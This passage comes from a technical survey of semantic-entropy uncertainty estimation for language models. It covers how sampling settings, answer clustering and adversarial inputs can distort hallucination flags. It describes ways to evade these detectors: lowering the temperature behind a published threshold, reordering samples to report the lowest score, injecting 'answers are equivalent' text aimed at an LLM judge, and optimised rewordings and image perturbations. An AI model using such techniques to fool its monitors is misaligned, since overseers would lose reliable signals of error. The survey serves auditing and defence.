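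The result is less reassuring for a system with a fixed threshold, because individual scores can change while AUROC stays steady. The software also shuffled the answer options before every draw, which added variation separate from the effect of temperature. A model that favours whichever option comes first will give different answers across draws at any temperature.

The exception was DeepSeek-R1-70B, which writes out its reasoning before answering. It lost both accuracy and calibration at temperature 1.0, where it had the highest AUROC of the ten models (0.898) and the worst expected calibration error (0.119). An operator who monitored only AUROC would have concluded that it had the best uncertainty scores.

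### Decoding methods that change what the samples represent

Temperature and top-p reshape the model's distribution, but the software still samples from it. Some decoding methods don't sample this way. Chain-of-thought decoding, for example, takes the most probable first tokens and writes one continuation from each. With ten branches, a first token with a probability of 0.9 gets one branch, and so does one with a probability of 0.001. The share of branches in a cluster therefore does not estimate how likely the model is to give the cluster's answer.

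*Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (Foodeei, Fan and Jaggi, 2025) compared this method with ordinary sampling on Llama-3.1-8B, using a temperature of 0.4 for both. On 500 reading-comprehension questions, mean semantic entropy rose from 0.41 to 1.53 and the average number of clusters from 1.9 to 5.1, while exact-match accuracy fell only from 27.6 to 24.3 percent. On news summaries, semantic entropy rose from 1.01 to 1.63, although an entropy based on token probabilities fell from 0.39 to 0.32. On programming problems, semantic entropy rose from 0.55 to 0.71, and the share of problems the model solved within two attempts also rose, from 34 to 51 percent.

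With a threshold of 0.7, the average reading-comprehension question would go from accepted to flagged, and the threshold would be about two standard deviations below the new mean. An operator who switched to this method to improve the answers, and kept using its branches as samples, would flag nearly all of these questions.

Speculative sampling, by contrast, should in theory make the model faster without affecting semantic entropy. A small model drafts several tokens ahead, and the large model accepts or replaces them by a rule that preserves its own distribution. Foodeei and colleagues measured a semantic entropy of 1.10 on the summaries with speculative sampling and 1.01 with ordinary sampling, but the scores varied widely enough that the difference could be due to chance. A host can therefore adopt speculative sampling with little risk to the score, provided that the implementation follows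 the rule.

### How many samples the estimator sees

Reducing the number of samples also makes a model look more certain. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.9, five samples will all give that answer 59 percent of the time, and ten samples will 35 percent of the time. The estimated entropy is then 0, although the true entropy is 0.33 if the model has only one other answer.

The sample size also caps the score, because N samples can form at most N clusters. The table shows the effect on the wrong sotorasib answer, which has a true entropy of 0.80 and should be above the threshold.

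| Number of samples | Highest possible entropy | Chance that the system flags the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.69 | 0% |
| 3 | 1.10 | 8% |
| 5 | 1.61 | 25% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 47% |

With two samples, the system cannot flag any answer. Cutting the number of samples from ten to five roughly halves the chance of flagging this one. Even with ten, the system misses it more often than not, mainly because EGFR, which has a probability of 0.1, is absent from 35 percent of batches of ten.

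An entropy calculated from sample counts is too low on average, by roughly (K − 1)/(2N) when there are K possible meanings and the number of samples N is large enough to find most of them. For the answer with probability 0.9 and one alternative, the average score is 0.22 with five samples and 0.27 with ten. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) compared discrete semantic entropy from ten samples with a reference value, the weighted version from a hundred samples, on five instruction-tuned models and four question sets. The ten-sample score was lower than the reference on average.

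On biomedical questions, some of which have up to 15 accepted answers, the mean squared error was between 1.64 and 2.04, depending on the model. This corresponds to a typical error of 1.3 to 1.4 nats on a scale with a maximum of 2.30. On HotpotQA, the mean squared error was between 0.09 and 0.68.

Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species, because a short survey misses the rare ones. One of their corrections estimates how complete the sample is from the number of clusters that contain a single answer, f₁:

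C = 1 − f₁/N

It then multiplies each cluster's share p by C and gives extra weight to clusters that a sample of this size could easily have missed:

H = −Σ C·p·log(C·p) / (1 − (1 − C·p)ᴺ)

This raises the score from 0.80 to 1.00 for a 7/2/1 split, from 0.64 to 1.00 for 8/1/1, and from 0.33 to 0.53 for 9/1. The system would now flag the 8/1/1 split, which it misses with the uncorrected score. A unanimous sample stays at 0 because it has no single-answer cluster to indicate that other answers may be missing. The correction therefore helps when an attack suppresses only some of the disagreement, but not when it suppresses all of it. It also makes false doubt easier to produce, since each stray answer now adds more to the score.

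McCabe and colleagues combined this estimate with a second one based on how strongly the answers entail one another. The combined version had the lowest error of the three they compared for every model and question set. On the biomedical questions, it reduced Gemma-3-12B's mean squared error from 1.79 to 0.69. An operator who adopts any such correction has to choose a new threshold, because nearly all the scores above 0 go up.

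Kuhn and colleagues found that fewer than 20 samples are often enough despite these errors, but they judged the scores by AUROC, which can stay high when an underestimate affects right and wrong answers alike. A threshold in nats is no longer right if the number of samples changes after the developer has chosen it, because the size of the underestimate changes too.

Cost gives operators a reason to take fewer samples, especially with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before each answer. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested self-consistency confidence on three open reasoning models and 17 sets of questions. Going from eight samples to two reduced its AUROC from 0.79 to 0.71 in mathematics, from 0.76 to 0.67 in the sciences and from 0.71 to 0.63 in the humanities. With two samples, the score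 is 1 if they agree and 0.5 if they don't, so it can only sort answers into two groups.

### When the threshold no longer fits

A threshold chosen on one set of questions may not suit another. Bakman and colleagues found that most of the estimators they tested were highly sensitive to such a mismatch. A threshold set to catch 80 percent of wrong answers on arithmetic problems may therefore catch noticeably more or fewer on trivia questions.

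In that experiment only the questions changed. Changing the sampling settings can also move the scores, as chain-of-thought decoding did, and the settings often change when the model does. Del and colleagues used the settings each model's developers recommend, which were a temperature and top-p of 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b but 0.6 and 0.95 for the other two. Someone who switches between gpt-oss-20b and either of the others, following the documentation for both, will also change the temperature, and the old threshold will have no clear meaning.

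Recalibrating the threshold corrects for moderate changes. If a lower temperature shrinks all the scores but keeps most of them distinct, a lower threshold restores the old detection rate. Recalibration fails once most scores are 0, because no threshold can separate answers with the same score.

An operator who wants fewer flags could raise the threshold. Moving it from 0.7 to 1.0 lets through answers whose samples split 7/2/1 or 7/1/1/1, and the AUROC in the product's documentation remains accurate. But a customer may ask what the threshold is. A less visible method is to publish a threshold that the supplier tuned honestly at temperature 1 and then draw the samples at 0.5. The published threshold is still the one in use, and the wrong sotorasib answer passes with a score of about 0.35.

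### What a deployer should fix and record

Developers should store each score with its settings, including the temperature, top-p, top-k, any penalty on repeated phrases, the decoding method, the number of samples, the threshold and the exact versions of the model and the entropy formula. The log should contain both the values the caller requested and those the host applied, because a host can override a request or substitute a default. If any of these values change, the developer should recalibrate before relying on another score.

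The log should also hold the sampled texts and their random seeds. If a cache returns a stored response to a repeated prompt, or the software reuses one seed, all ten samples are identical and the score is 0 for every question. An auditor can notice the copies in the stored texts and recalculate the score.

Logs help only if the party that keeps them is honest. A customer who cannot see the logs can still send the same batch of questions every week, including some that the model answers inconsistently, and track how many of the uncertainty scores are 0. A sudden rise suggests a lower temperature, fewer samples or a new model. The customer should mix these questions into ordinary traffic, because a host that recognised them could use the proper settings only for the test.

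## Errors in grouping answers by meaning

Even when the sampling settings are sound, a program can misgroup the ten answers by meaning. It can cause false doubt by splitting answers that mean the same thing, or false certainty by merging answers that don't. In the sotorasib example, G12C and G12D differ by one letter. If the program treats them as the same answer, the 7/2/1 split becomes 9/1 and the wrong answer passes.

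### Greedy assignment and the order of the samples

Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa-large as the entailment model. It classifies one text's relation to another as entailment, neutral or contradiction. Two answers match only if it labels each as entailing the other.

The algorithm compares each new answer with only the first member of each cluster, so its result is reliable only if A matches C in meaning whenever A matches B and B matches C. A classifier that sometimes accepts near-matches breaks that rule. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters might therefore depend on the order of comparison, though they did not find this a noticeable problem in practice.

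Suppose the ten samples are four of "KRAS G12D", three of a truncated "KRAS G12", two of "KRAS G12C" and one of "EGFR". The classifier wrongly matches "KRAS G12" with both "KRAS G12D" and "KRAS G12C", but keeps those two apart. Each answer joins the oldest cluster that it matches.

| First KRAS answer in the list | Clusters | Semantic entropy | Outcome at 0.7 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12D | 7/2/1 | 0.80 | flagged |
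| KRAS G12C | 5/4/1 | 0.94 | flagged |
| KRAS G12 | 9/1 | 0.33 | accepted |

The same ten texts pass in a third of random orders, those in which the truncated name comes first among the nine KRAS answers. An outsider can't control the order, but an operator could regroup the stored samples in several orders and report the lowest score. An auditor with the same texts could detect this by regrouping them too.

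*HEDGE* (2025), a method for models that answer questions about images, tests every pair of answers in both directions, then merges all answers connected by a chain of matches. Order no longer matters, but these ten samples would always be grouped 9/1, because even one truncated name is enough to link the two full ones. *HEDGE* also has a filter to keep contradictory answers apart, but it would help here only if the entailment model classified G12C and G12D as contradictory.

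### One right answer in several clusters

Now suppose that all ten samples give the right answer, G12C. Five contain only the name, three read "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C", and two also include the fact that the mutation occurs in some lung cancers. The score depends on how the program groups these three forms.

| How the program compares the answers | Clusters | Semantic entropy | Outcome at 0.7 nats |
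|---|---|---|---|
| Extracts the protein name first | 10 | 0 | accepted |
| Matches the name with the short sentence only | 8/2 | 0.50 | accepted |
| Matches none of the three forms | 5/3/2 | 1.03 | flagged |
| Matches none, and the two longer answers add different details | 5/3/1/1 | 1.17 | flagged |

Even a perfect entailment model would produce the 8/2 split, because the longer sentence implies the shorter one but the shorter one does not imply the detail about lung cancer. The two-way test therefore treats added detail as a difference in meaning by design. The 5/3/2 split occurs when the model also fails to match the bare name with the sentence. This mistake is easy to make because the two mean the same thing only if the model reads the name as an answer to the question.

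*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) measured how much differences in length affect entailment scores. For each of 1,000 questions, it paired the shortest and longest correct answers among 20 samples, such as "Charles Darwin" and a sentence that also gives the publication date of *The Origin of Species*. The entailment probability, averaged over both directions, was only 0.291. The paper's own measure, designed to compare the facts that answer the question, gave 0.801. These pairs are the most extreme in length, so ordinary pairs should score higher. A measure that scores matching pairs high is also useful only if it scores conflicting pairs low.

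Pishehvar and colleagues ran into this problem while building their system. When a model was asked for the capital of Australia, several samples correctly named Canberra but added false details, including a wrong region and invented history. Because the longer answers did not follow from the short ones, the entropy reached its maximum even though nearly every sample agreed on the capital. The researchers fixed this by extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping. A low score now supports only the short answer, Canberra, and not the invented history that the user may also read.

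They also found that attaching the question to each answer, as Kuhn and colleagues had done, made their general-purpose classifier miss entailment even between nearly identical texts, because the format was unlike its training data. They therefore left the question out by default. But a classifier that never sees the question has to judge bare fragments like "KRAS G12C". Either choice can split answers that all mean the same thing into different groups, so developers have to test which one works for their classifier.

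McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with a person's labels for answers by GPT-4o-mini. On questions where the person judged all the answers equivalent, an entailment classifier that was not given the question kept 89 percent of the pairs together, and a language model judge kept 80 percent. With ten samples, a 9/1 split keeps 80 percent of the pairs together and has a semantic entropy of 0.33, so an error of that size would not get a correct answer flagged.

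Answers that express uncertainty can also be wrongly split into separate clusters. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) had Claude 4.5 check the clusters for 100 real Google queries, and people then reviewed its judgements. The remaining 6 percent of errors were mainly wordy refusals and statements of ignorance that the entailment model had failed to group. This usually does little harm, since the system should flag a model whose answers repeatedly express ignorance.

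### Random mistakes and systematic ones

Kuhn and colleagues' grouping method was 92.7 percent accurate on TriviaQA and 95.5 percent accurate on a reading-comprehension set, judged against 300 answers they labelled by hand. At a sampling temperature of 1.5, it was only 61 percent accurate on 100 further judgements, because many of the answers were nonsensical combinations of words. An operator who raises the temperature therefore also makes the clusters less reliable.

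*MERGE* (2025) tests entailment models by replacing small expressions in sentence pairs. The models judged 97 percent of the variants correctly when they had judged the original pair correctly, and about 80 percent when they had not. As a rough illustration, suppose the program compares nine of ten equivalent answers with the first one, in both directions, and each verdict is independently right with probability 0.97. All 18 verdicts would be right 58 percent of the time, so the program would often split the answers into separate groups. But one or two stray answers leave H at or below 0.64. The answer is flagged only if there are at least three strays, which would happen about 1 percent of the time.

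Independent mistakes therefore cause little false doubt at this threshold. A consistent difference in form between the samples is more dangerous, because the same mistake then affects many comparisons. Arakelyan (2024), in *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning*, looked for such weaknesses by generating rewordings that kept the meaning and recording how often entailment models changed their predictions. The tests found significant inconsistencies in models that included DeBERTa at several sizes. They used sentence pairs from standard benchmarks, not sampled answers, so they show that entailment models are fragile but do not measure the effect on semantic entropy.

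False certainty takes fewer mistakes. Merging any two clusters of the 7/2/1 split leaves only two, and two clusters always have an entropy below the 0.7 threshold. *Anchor and Check* (2026) replaced exact matching of short answers with a small entailment model on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. In an audit of 200 merged pairs, 8 percent were clearly wrong. The AUROC of every agreement-based method also fell by 1.1 to 2.6 points, although the entailment model was meant to help by recognising paraphrases. The result comes from one small model, and the paper does not present it as a general property of entailment. Still, the result suggests that exact matching is a reasonable choice when answers are names or numbers.

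### Requests for varied style, length or language

There appears to be no published attack aimed at the grouping step, but the accidental failures suggest how one could work. A request in the prompt or a retrieved document for answers of varied style, length or language could split one cluster into three or more without changing the model's factual answer. The attacker would not need to know anything about the question. Most estimators withstood typos in the question, but typos do not instruct the model to vary the form of its answers.

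Varied length is probably the most effective, given the entailment score of 0.291 and the Canberra case. Varied language might work as well against a classifier trained mainly on English, which might not match "Germany" with "Deutschland". Models can also mix languages without an attacker. Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that models often replied in English to questions in other languages, and wrote prompts in each language telling them not to.

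Datta and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. The models' accuracy fell sharply in the languages with less training data. The detectors' performance often fell several times less than accuracy did, and sometimes improved. Semantic entropy and a version of SelfCheckGPT did worse than classifiers trained on the models' internal states, but those classifiers did poorly when trained only on English and tested on another language.

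These results are encouraging for ordinary use in other languages, but they do not cover an English entailment model. Datta and colleagues computed semantic entropy by grouping answers with LaBSE, which turns text in many languages into comparable embeddings, and native speakers helped choose the similarity threshold. The prompts also kept the answers to a question in one language. Translating every answer and extracting its main claim before grouping would remove much of an attacker's ability to manipulate the groups, as long as the extraction keeps qualifiers such as "not" or "formerly".

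### When a language model does the grouping

Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as their entailment model in part of their work. The prompt, which McCabe and colleagues reproduce, contains the question and two possible answers. The model must decide whether the first answer entails the second and reply with entailment, contradiction or neutral.

Such a judge follows instructions, unlike a classifier such as DeBERTa, and its input includes the sampled answers, so instructions in those answers could influence its labels. A planted document might lead the answering model to include a sentence addressed to the judge in each sample, stating that the answers are equivalent. If the judge obeyed, all ten samples would land in one cluster and H would be 0, even if the answers contradicted one another. Limiting the judge to three labels does not prevent this, since the attacker only needs it to choose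 "entailment". This attack, too, is a hypothesis that has not been tested.

A user might notice the attack, because the displayed answer comes from the same document and would probably contain the same sentence. Extracting a short answer before grouping would remove the sentence, but if another language model does the extracting, the attacker can target that model with instructions instead. A plain program that copies out a number or an option letter can't follow instructions, but it works only for answers in a fixed format.

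### Questions with several right answers

Correct clusters can also mislead, because some questions have more than one right answer. Asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, a model can correctly say heat, fuel or oxygen. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) estimates the shares of these answers as 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29, based on how often each fact appears in Wikipedia. A model that answers in those proportions gives only correct answers, but their entropy is 1.09, so a system with the 0.7 threshold will usually flag it.

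Tomov and colleagues separate ambiguity from ignorance with a standard identity. Let p\* be the distribution of right answers and p the distribution of the model's answers. Then

CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

The cross-entropy on the left side is the total uncertainty. H(p\*) is the ambiguity of the question. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution is from the right one, and Tomov and colleagues treat it as the model's ignorance. With a single right answer, H(p\*) is 0 and the ignorance is −log p(right answer). High entropy then implies ignorance, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't give much of it to the right answer.

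When a question can have several right answers, the link fails. Take any distribution p over K answers. If p\* equals p, the model's ignorance is 0. If the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, the model gives it probability at most 1/K, so the ignorance is at least log K. The model's answers have the same distribution in both cases, so no formula that uses only p can distinguish them.

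Tomov and colleagues tested six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often a higher uncertainty score went with greater ignorance, using a scale that is interpreted like AUROC. Semantic entropy scored 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, which they treat as having one right answer per question. It scored 0.52 to 0.59 on 468 questions with several right answers, and 0.57 to 0.67 on a larger set of 2,553. On the most ambiguous questions, many of the estimators ranked the models' ignorance in the wrong order. Varied answers to these questions tend to mean that the model knows several right answers.

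This measure is stricter than most users need. If the question asks for one princess in *Frozen*, a model that always answers Elsa is always right, but its KL divergence is infinite because it never answers Anna. The contrast with TriviaQA may also be less clear-cut than it looks. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the uncertainty on TriviaQA to ambiguity in its questions and answers.

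Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, avoid the first objection by accepting any valid answer. They wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one that asks for any of several, and one too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 methods on five models. Semantic entropy's average PRR was 0.589 on the single-answer questions and 0.429 on those with several valid answers. It was 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions, where only a request for clarification counted as a right response to a vague one. Every method did worse in both of these settings than on single-answer questions alone. A method based on stated confidence lost the most from multiple valid answers, dropping from 0.611 to 0.262.

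A tool that rewrites users' questions before sending them to a model could exploit this by dropping a qualifier, so that several answers become correct. The sampled answers would then differ legitimately, and no improvement to the clustering would correct the score. The remedy is to compare the rewritten question with the original.

### Kernel Language Entropy

Clustering treats two answers as either the same in meaning or different, with no degrees of similarity. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that semantic entropy therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as sharply as from "house". The paper's alternative measures how similar each pair of answers is and calculates an entropy from all the pairs together.

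The version that McCabe and colleagues implemented gives each pair of answers a weight. In each direction, an entailment verdict adds 1, a neutral verdict 0.5 and a contradiction 0, so the weight runs from 0 to 2. The weights form a matrix W, and D is a diagonal matrix of its row sums. The method then calculates

L = D − W

K = exp(−tL), with t = 0.3

KLE = −Σ λ log λ

K is called the heat kernel. If each answer were a point on a network, K would describe how heat placed at one point spreads to the others in time t, with stronger links carrying more heat. The program rescales K so that its diagonal sums to 1. Its eigenvalues λ then also sum to 1 and act much like cluster shares. Their entropy is the von Neumann entropy, which physicists use for mixtures of quantum states.

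The table compares the two measures for ten samples, calculated from these formulas.

| Ten samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Kernel Language Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All entail one another | 0 | 0.15 |
| One meaning in forms split 5/3/2, with entailment in one direction between forms | 1.03 | 0.36 |
| Three contradictory answers split 5/3/2 | 1.03 | 1.70 |
| All neutral to one another | 2.30 | 1.30 |
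| All contradict one another | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Semantic entropy gives the harmless 5/3/2 split and the real disagreement the same score, while Kernel Language Entropy gives them very different scores. Kernel Language Entropy should therefore be much harder to manipulate by asking for answers of varied length, as long as the longer answers still imply the shorter ones.

Neutral labels remain a weakness. Ten samples that all name Canberra but add different details are neutral to one another and score 1.30, compared with 0.15 for a unanimous set. Ten unrelated guesses also score 1.30 if the entailment model labels them neutral instead of contradictory. An attacker could make consistent answers look uncertain by adding varied details, or make conflicting answers look more certain by phrasing them so that they seem unrelated. A developer who switches to this measure also needs a new threshold,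 because its scores run from 0.15 to 2.30 with ten samples.

Nikitin and colleagues report that Kernel Language Entropy gave better results than earlier methods across 60 combinations of model and task. McCabe and colleagues later ranked 11 estimators by how well they detected wrong answers, and placed Kernel Language Entropy in the top three and semantic entropy seventh or lower. Neither comparison tested the estimators under attack.

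### Word overlap and embeddings

Semantic nearest-neighbour entropy, from *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025), also avoids clusters. For each of n answers, it adds up the similarities to all the answers:

SNNE = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Σⱼ exp(f(aᵢ, aⱼ) / τ)

Here f is a similarity function and τ sets how strongly differences in similarity count. If f is constant within clusters and ignores similarity between them, the formula reduces to discrete semantic entropy. A graded f reduces the penalty for a near-match that a strict classifier would reject.

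The result depends heavily on f. McCabe and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share, because the method's developers had reported it as the best choice. By that measure, the correct answer "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" is more similar to the wrong answer "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12D" (0.75) than to the correct but shorter answer "KRAS G12C" (0.67). A prompt that asks for long, uniformly worded sentences could therefore hide a disagreement over one word.

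Embeddings can be used to compare overall meaning with one pass over the answers instead of a judgment on every pair. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) groups answers by the distance between their embeddings and chooses the number of clusters by how compact and well separated they are. Its detection performance was competitive with that of entailment-based grouping. As described, though, the algorithm considers only two or more clusters unless the embeddings are practically identical, so ten paraphrases of one right answer would never score 0. The algorithm weights each answer by its full probability, which is usually much lower for long answers, so a few long outlying answers should add little to the entropy.

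Sankalpana, Vipulanandan and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Graph Kernel Entropy (EGKE)*, keep the kernel calculation but replace the entailment verdicts with a weight based on the distance d between two embeddings:

w = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

The measure's average AUROC was 0.793 across 30 combinations of model and question set, though it roughly tied with semantic entropy in head-to-head comparisons. The best setting was σ = 0.1, the smallest tested. With unit-length embeddings, a pair of answers with a cosine similarity of 0.99 then gets a weight of 0.37, and a pair at 0.95 gets 0.007. The measure is graded in principle, but at this setting it treats all but nearly identical answers as unrelated, so paraphrases could still inflate it.

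Loosening the setting can group answers that differ in meaning. When McCabe and colleagues widened the radius of an embedding-based clustering method from 0.05 to 0.15, it agreed with a person's labels on 66 percent of answer pairs, down from 82 percent, for questions that had drawn several meanings. The wider radius probably merged different answers. Sankalpana and colleagues also warn that a general-purpose embedding model may miss distinctions in specialised fields such as biomedicine, where a single letter can separate the right protein from the wrong one.

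## Inputs found by optimisation

In most of the attacks and accidents described so far, a person chose the wording, the document or the settings. An attacker can instead have a program try many versions of an input and keep the one that moves a chosen number, the objective, furthest. A constraint limits which versions count, for example to questions that keep their meaning or images that look almost the same. Bakman and colleagues' search for a confident instruction was a small example of this, but it produced one instruction for all questions, while the searches below find a separate input for each question or image.

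### Why the search needs a stand-in

Semantic entropy is a poor objective for an optimisation search, even when it is the target of the attack. Efficient searches follow a gradient, which shows how the objective would respond to a tiny change in the input. The discrete score has no useful gradient because it changes only when a sample moves to another cluster. It is also noisy. In the sotorasib example, with ten samples, the same input scores above or below the 0.7 threshold about equally often, so a program that tests each candidate this way will often accept one that scored better only by chance.

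An attacker could still search by trial and error, at the cost of many more samples. It is cheaper to replace the entropy with something the model computes exactly in one pass, such as the probability q of one chosen answer. If there are K possible meanings, q puts a ceiling on the true entropy:

H ≤ −q log q − (1 − q) log(1 − q) + (1 − q) log(K − 1)

If a model assigns probability q = 0.95 to one of four options, the entropy H is at most 0.25, however the remaining probability is divided among the other three. An attacker who raises q for a wrong answer therefore creates false certainty without sampling or clustering any answers.

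False doubt is harder to optimise for, because the objective has to spread probability over several other answers as well as lower the right answer's probability. If the right answer's probability falls to 0.5, H is 0.69 when one other answer takes the rest and 1.24 when three share it equally. *Chatter Attack* (2026), a method for making reasoning models waste computation, includes a term that rewards high entropy over each next token. A similar term might be a proxy for false doubt, but much of the added variation could be in wording, which clustering is meant to remove.

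Gradient-based searches require access to the model's weights. An attacker who can also change the weights may not need to search, because fine-tuning can alter the model's uncertainty signal for every input or only for inputs with a trigger.

### The first attacks, on image classifiers

The idea of changing a model's confidence without changing its answer goes back to 2021, when Galil and El-Yaniv attacked image classifiers in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their method makes tiny changes to each image to lower the model's confidence if its label is right and raise it if the label is wrong, rejecting any change that alters the label. The attacker therefore needs the true labels or a good substitute, such as another accurate model.

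The measure of damage was the average error rate among accepted images across all confidence cut-offs. On five networks, changes of at most half a percent of the brightness range raised this average from 7–9 percent to 19–44 percent without changing accuracy. In these tests the attacker had no access to the target network's internals and optimised the images against a set of other networks.

One of Galil and El-Yaniv's targets, Monte Carlo dropout, resembles repeated sampling. It runs the same image through a network many times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and calculates an entropy from the averaged predictions. On one network, an attack aimed at the ordinary confidence score from a single pass, with nothing switched off, raised the average error rate from about 9.5 to 21.3 percent, whether the method used 10 passes or 30. When the attacker had full access and aimed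 at the many-pass entropy directly, the larger changes to the image did less harm than those aimed at the single pass. An attack on a simpler substitute can evidently defeat an estimator, and repeating the measurement need not prevent this. The result is only an analogy for language models, because dropout varies the network, while semantic entropy relies on variation in the sampled tokens.

### Rewording a question until the model gets it wrong

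In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) searched for rewordings of multiple-choice questions that raised the probability of the most likely wrong option. They used 347 MMLU questions that all their main target models answered correctly. Each rewording had to be fluent and keep the original meaning, which GPT-4.1-mini judged by five criteria, including whether the two versions implied each other and whether the correct answer stayed the same. In one successful case, a question asking for p in 24 = 2p became a question about which number gives 24 when doubled, and the model answered 8.

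The search needs only the probabilities of the option letters, not the model's weights. GPT-4o-mini originally assigned almost no probability to the wrong options. The search raised their log-probability by about 8 on average, which multiplies the probability by several thousand.

Liang and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model picks a wrong option and then gives a false or unfaithful explanation. They report how often this happens in one try, and at least once in 30 tries, at temperature 1. They did not measure entropy or agreement among samples, but dividing the one-try rate by the 30-try rate gives a useful substitute, the average share of tries that succeeded among questions where at least one did. The figures below are simple averages over the 16 subjects, calculated from their published results.

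| Model | Original wording, at least once in 30 tries | Reworded, one try | Reworded, at least once in 30 tries | Share of tries that succeeded, where any did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 29% | 83% | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 17% | 33% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1% | 18% | 28% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 5% | 25% | 35% | 0.71 |

The attack worked on far more questions with Llama than with the two OpenAI models, but Llama gave the wrong answer in only about a third of the tries. For such a question, the answer drawn at a low temperature would often still be right, but the samples would now disagree, which is false doubt. The OpenAI models usually gave the wrong answer on the questions where the attack worked. The most extreme case is GPT-4 on college computer science, where the success rate was 85 percent in one try and 86 percent within 30. Nearly every sample must have been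 wrong on the affected questions, so semantic entropy would have been close to 0. That success rate comes from only a few questions, since the GPT-4 test used about a hundred across all 16 subjects.

These averages combine questions on which all the samples agreed with questions on which they were divided. The format also makes the attack easier, because the model has to name its option before explaining it, so the probability of one letter determines the answer. Liang and colleagues did not test models that reason before answering.

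The reported constraint violations are close to zero. For the three models in the method comparison, the checker found no change of meaning in any final wording, and the wordings read as fluently as the originals. An older method that optimises individual tokens mostly produced gibberish, failed the meaning check 96 to 98 percent of the time and succeeded less often than the unaltered questions. But the same checker both enforced the constraint and measured the violations. Two people reviewed a sample of its judgements. Of the pairs it had accepted as equivalent, one reviewer agreed on 77 percent and the other on 68 percent. Some of the successes may therefore come from questions whose meaning had shifted slightly.

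An outsider can seldom reword a user's question, but query-rewriting tools do so routinely. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) reworded questions about retrieved documents while keeping the documents fixed. The rewordings found by their searches made ten models less faithful to the documents, with a drop of up to 50 percent for GPT-5-mini.

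Their general objective is the average unfaithfulness of the model's sampled answers. It doesn't reward agreement among those answers, since ten different errors score as well as ten identical ones. Some of their searches used the narrower target phrase "Unable to answer" for every question. If such a search succeeds completely, all the samples contain the same refusal and semantic entropy is 0, even though the documents may well contain the answer.

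### Changing an image and keeping the answer

The most thorough study of attacks that change a model's confidence but not its answer concerns models that answer questions about images. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, tested four models with 2 to 12 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Each of the 12 model–benchmark pairs had 1,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. The attacker could change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, and the model's most probable answer had to stay byte-for-byte identical.

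The attack targeted seven readouts, or methods of estimating a model's confidence. They included the probability of the answer's tokens, classifiers trained on the model's internal states, and a measure of how stable the answer is when those states change slightly. Before the attack, the median AUROC of the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and benchmark. When the attacker knew which answers were right, the median fell to 0.09 or lower on every model and benchmark. Of the 84 combinations of readout, model and benchmark, 83 ended with an AUROC below 0.5, meaning the scores tended to rank wrong answers as more trustworthy than right ones.

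A real attacker may not know which answers are right, so in a second version the attacker used the model's original confidence as a guide, lowering it where it was high and raising it where it was low. Khanmohammadi and colleagues ran this version on the only two readouts for which they had separate reference data, both classifiers on internal states. AUROC fell to between 0.26 and 0.46 in all 12 combinations.

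They also simulated a system with a fixed threshold that accepted 10 percent of the wrong answers on untouched images. In the worst combination, the attack made the system accept 85 percent of the wrong answers it had previously rejected, and accuracy among accepted answers fell from 74 to 18 percent.

To explain the one surviving profile, they split every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one into two groups. In same-answer pairs the model gave the same text for both images, for example "yes" correctly for one and wrongly for the other. In cross-answer pairs the texts differ. AUROC is an average over all pairs, so it divides exactly:

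AUROC = w × (AUROC on same-answer pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUROC on cross-answer pairs)

Here w is the proportion of same-answer pairs. The text cannot separate a same-answer pair, so only the confidence score can. The attack defeats the score if it can push the pair's two values past each other. On a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, about half of the pairs share an answer. For Molmo2-4B with one of the readouts, the attack could make the score ranges overlap in only 36 percent of same-answer pairs. AUROC was 0.567 on same-answer pairs and 0.467 on cross-answer pairs. The overall AUROC was 0.520, so close to chance that the readout hardly survived the attack. InternVL3.5-2B had a similar proportion of same-answer pairs, but nearly all their ranges overlapped, and its AUROC was 0.002.

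The attacker needs the model's weights, control of the image and a separate search for every image. An image optimised against one model lowered the AUROC of another model's token probabilities by at most 0.05, compared with 0.44 to 0.76 for the model it targeted. Training a more robust classifier as a defence made it perform worse on unmodified images. Another defence, averaging a readout over noisy copies of the image, gave an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.78 under the original attack, but the researchers then wrote an attack that accounted for the averaging and lowered it to between 0.10 and 0.20.

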